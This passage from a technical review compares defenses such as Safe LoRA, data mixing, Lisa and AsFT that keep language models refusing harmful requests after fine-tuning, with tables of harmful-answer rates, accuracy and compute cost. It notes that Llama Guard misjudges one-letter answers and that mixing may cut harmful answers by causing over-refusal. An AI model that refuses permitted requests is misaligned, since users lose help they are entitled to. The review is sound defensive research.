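| True-or-false reading | 72.0% / 5.1% | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.4% / 7.1% | 90.7% / 10.0% |

On mathematics, Safe LoRA's safest checkpoint keeps only 17% of the gain from fine-tuning, so few customers would want it. Its most accurate checkpoint keeps 97% of the gain and gives fewer than half as many harmful answers as LoRA, so here Safe LoRA improves safety even at nearly equal accuracy.

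On science reasoning, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint is four points less accurate than LoRA and gives harmful answers almost twice as often. The safest checkpoint gives about six fewer harmful answers in 1,840 than LoRA, but is six points less accurate. On true-or-false reading questions, Safe LoRA matches LoRA's accuracy but is less safe.

Learning less cannot fully explain the 2.5% on mathematics, because that is also below the original model's 5.1%. Luck may explain some of it. If 20 checkpoints all had a true rate of 5% and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate among them would be about 4% on 1,840 requests. The comparison also omits the safest plain LoRA checkpoint. Plain LoRA had 20 checkpoints too, and one of them may have been nearly as accurate as the reported one and considerably safer.

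The results for the Qwen models are less consistent.

| Model | Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 78.1% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| | Science reasoning | 29.5% / 27.0% | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| | Multiple-choice science | 78.2% / 27.0% | 86.9% / 48.7% | 84.8% / 4.5% | 85.9% / 5.8% |
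| | True-or-false reading | 87.2% / 27.0% | 90.1% / 5.2% | 88.0% / 4.5% | 89.9% / 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 71.0% / 5.1% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| | Science reasoning | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% | 75.9% / 9.7% |
| | Multiple-choice science | 86.4% / 6.8% | 91.0% / 35.8% | 91.5% / 18.3% | 91.8% / 18.6% |
| | True-or-false reading | 87.3% / 6.8% | 91.3% / 7.1% | 90.3% / 6.5% | 90.9% / 8.2% |

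On mathematics, both Qwen models were safer with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA, and five to six points more accurate. Plain training may have made too large an update, which the projection then shrank. Scaling the update by a constant would test this. On science reasoning, no Safe LoRA checkpoint of Qwen3-8B was as safe as the LoRA checkpoint chosen purely for accuracy.

The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint gave fewer harmful answers than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and more in the other five, though two of the 16 were practically ties. This advantage is modest and depends heavily on the task.

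Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test mixing. They chose Safe LoRA partly because it edits the same checkpoints that plain LoRA produces, so the two can be compared directly without new training. Testing mixing with one amount of safety data would take 64 more training runs across their full grid, or 16 with only the best rank and layers for each model and task.

### Harmful requests answered with one word

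Safe LoRA's largest apparent success is with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science, where harmful answers fall from 48.7% to 5.8% at almost the same accuracy. Much of that drop may come from how Llama Guard scores one-letter answers, which it often marks as unsafe, rather than from any gain in safety. In one example, a user claims to have murdered a friend and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence, and Llama Guard marks the answer "FALSE" from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on true-or-false questions as harmful.

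If Safe LoRA keeps the model writing in sentences, the judge can assess its answers properly, while wrongly flagging some of plain LoRA's answers as unsafe. Matching the two on task accuracy does not remove this problem, because a model that answers everything with a letter can score very well on multiple choice.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model (they used GPT-2), and a high value is a sign that the answers may be incoherent. A comparison could also count unusable answers separately, as neither safe nor harmful. The researchers also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the user's task, since a model that only answers multiple-choice questions could still pick a harmful option.

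### What each defense costs

Alssum and colleagues trained on 5,000 task examples for three passes in batches of five, which takes 3,000 steps. Adding 250 safety examples increases that number by only 5%. Mixing requires nothing else except the refusals themselves, which a provider can reuse for every customer.

Ham and colleagues timed several defenses on one A100 GPU, with 1,000 user examples and, for mixing, 100 safety examples.

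| Method | Preparation, once per model | Training, per customer | After training, per customer | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 3.93 min | 0 | 39.1 GB |
| Mixing | 0 | 4.21 min | 0 | 39.5 GB |
| Safe LoRA | 0 | 3.93 min | 0.89 min | 39.1 GB |
| Lisa | 0 | 11.42 min | 0 | 40.9 GB |
| AsFT | 1.71 min | 202.92 min | 0 | 119.1 GB |

Mixing added 0.28 minutes and Safe LoRA 0.89, so mixing added the least time of any defense in the table in this test. Safe LoRA's added time doesn't depend on the amount of training data, but mixing's grows with it. At this speed the two would take equal time at about 320 safety examples. *Q-realign* (2026), which proposes restoring refusals while compressing a model, likewise notes that the overhead of defenses built into training rises with the number of steps. Safe LoRA also needs the unaligned checkpoint, but the provider can keep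 it on disk and load it one layer at a time.

In measurements by Li and colleagues, SaLoRA's overhead was roughly 5% of plain LoRA's training time, about the same as mixing's. Some of the preparation must be repeated for every customer because SaLoRA's starting values depend on the customer's data.

EWC needs one backward pass per safety example to estimate the Fisher values, and the provider does this only once per aligned model. During fine-tuning, the penalty adds simple arithmetic for each weight but no extra pass through the model. Memory is the greater burden. In full fine-tuning of a model with seven billion weights, the original weights and the Fisher values take 28 gigabytes at two bytes per value. Alssum and colleagues give no timings for EWC.

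Hybrid methods use more compute when they process a batch of safety data at every step. Run this way, A-GEM and DER would each add 3,000 safety batches to the 3,000 task batches, while mixing adds 150. DER must also store the aligned model's logits. In tests by Yi and colleagues, SafeGrad, which also draws a safety batch at every step, used about two to four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning.

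Published timings disagree too much to rank methods that need similar amounts of compute. Compared with plain fine-tuning, Lisa took 2.9 times as long in tests by Ham and colleagues and used 2.5 times as much memory-time in tests by Yi and colleagues, but its developers measured only about 8% more time per step. In *Antibody* (2026), Lisa and plain fine-tuning both took 0.26 hours. Vaccine took 0.16 hours in the same comparison, even though it acts only during the original alignment and its fine-tuning stage should be identical to plain fine-tuning. If that figure is right, timings can differ by a third or more even when the method is the same.

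A method's implementation can also change how much compute it needs. Ham and colleagues found AsFT about 50 times slower than plain fine-tuning, and the order of multiplication could account for much of the slowdown. AsFT's penalty contains the product (I − C_aligned)BA, which is the same whichever multiplication is done first. But for a layer of width 4,096 and rank 32, computing BA first takes about 64 times as many multiplications in total as computing (I − C_aligned)B first.

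### Giving every method the same tuning budget

Trying several settings takes much more compute for some methods than for others. The table counts the training batches needed to try five settings of each defense in the setup with 5,000 task examples, assuming that DER draws a safety batch at every step.

| Method | Setting varied | Training batches for five settings | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
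| Mixing | 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples | 16,140 | None |
| Safe LoRA | Similarity threshold | 3,000 | Five projections |
| SaLoRA | Number of protected directions | 15,000 | Preparation |
| EWC | Penalty strength | 15,000 | One Fisher estimate |
| DER | Strength of logit matching | 30,000 | Stored logits |

Safe LoRA has an advantage here because the provider trains once and can then try any number of thresholds. The compute needed to test five settings of mixing would be enough to tune Safe LoRA's threshold on five different training recipes. The same compute would cover only two settings of DER. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs is therefore different from giving each the same total compute, and a careful paper would report results under both rules.

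Searching over thresholds takes little compute, but every setting of every method needs testing. With the test sets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, each mathematics checkpoint must answer 1,840 harmful requests and 1,319 problems, which could easily take longer than the projection. Providers who must choose a new threshold for each customer would have to repeat these tests each time.

Ham and colleagues tried several settings for Safe LoRA, Lisa and AsFT, so these defenses can be roughly compared at equal accuracy with the one version of mixing they tested. The figures are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on mathematics with a harmful fraction of 0.1.

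| Method | Setting | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Mixing | 100 safety examples | 21.5% | 69.8% |
| Safe LoRA | τ = 0.5 | 29.9% | 73.0% |
| | τ = 0.6 | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| | τ = 0.7 | 21.6% | 69.3% |
| Lisa | ρ = 10 | 26.8% | 69.1% |
| | ρ = 20 | 28.9% | 70.8% |
| AsFT | λ = 10 | 26.0% | 68.3% |
| | λ = 20 | 25.1% | 67.8% |

Ham and colleagues used τ = 0.6 in their main comparison, where Safe LoRA looks less safe than mixing but more accurate. At τ = 0.7 the two are almost identical on both measures. Linear interpolation between Safe LoRA's last two settings gives about 22.2% harmful answers at mixing's accuracy of 69.8%, essentially the same as mixing's 21.5%. Lisa and AsFT are less safe than mixing at similar accuracy. The graph has only one point for mixing, so it is unknown whether mixing can reach 73% accuracy or how safe it would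 be there.

Safe LoRA's higher accuracy may arise because plain fine-tuning made this model worse at mathematics, in which case undoing part of the update would improve both accuracy and safety. The main tables don't report the starting model's accuracy, which would show whether this happened. If it did, the customer would be better off without fine-tuning, and the share of the gain kept would be meaningless because there would be no gain.

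A matched experiment would first tune plain fine-tuning for accuracy and record the aligned model's scores before fine-tuning. It would then run each defense at five or more settings and plot harmful answers against accuracy, with one curve per method. Scaling down the fine-tuning update would give another curve, which any defense should beat. At each level of accuracy, the method with the lowest curve is best. The experimenter should choose settings on one set of harmful requests and report results on another, because the safest of many checkpoints may look safe partly by luck. Several random seeds would show whether the gap between two curves is larger than the variation between runs.

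These curves don't show over-refusal, and mixing in particular can lower ASR by making the model refuse more often in general. The experimenter could set a maximum refusal rate on XSTest in advance, such as five percentage points above the aligned model's rate, and drop any setting that exceeds it before drawing the curves.
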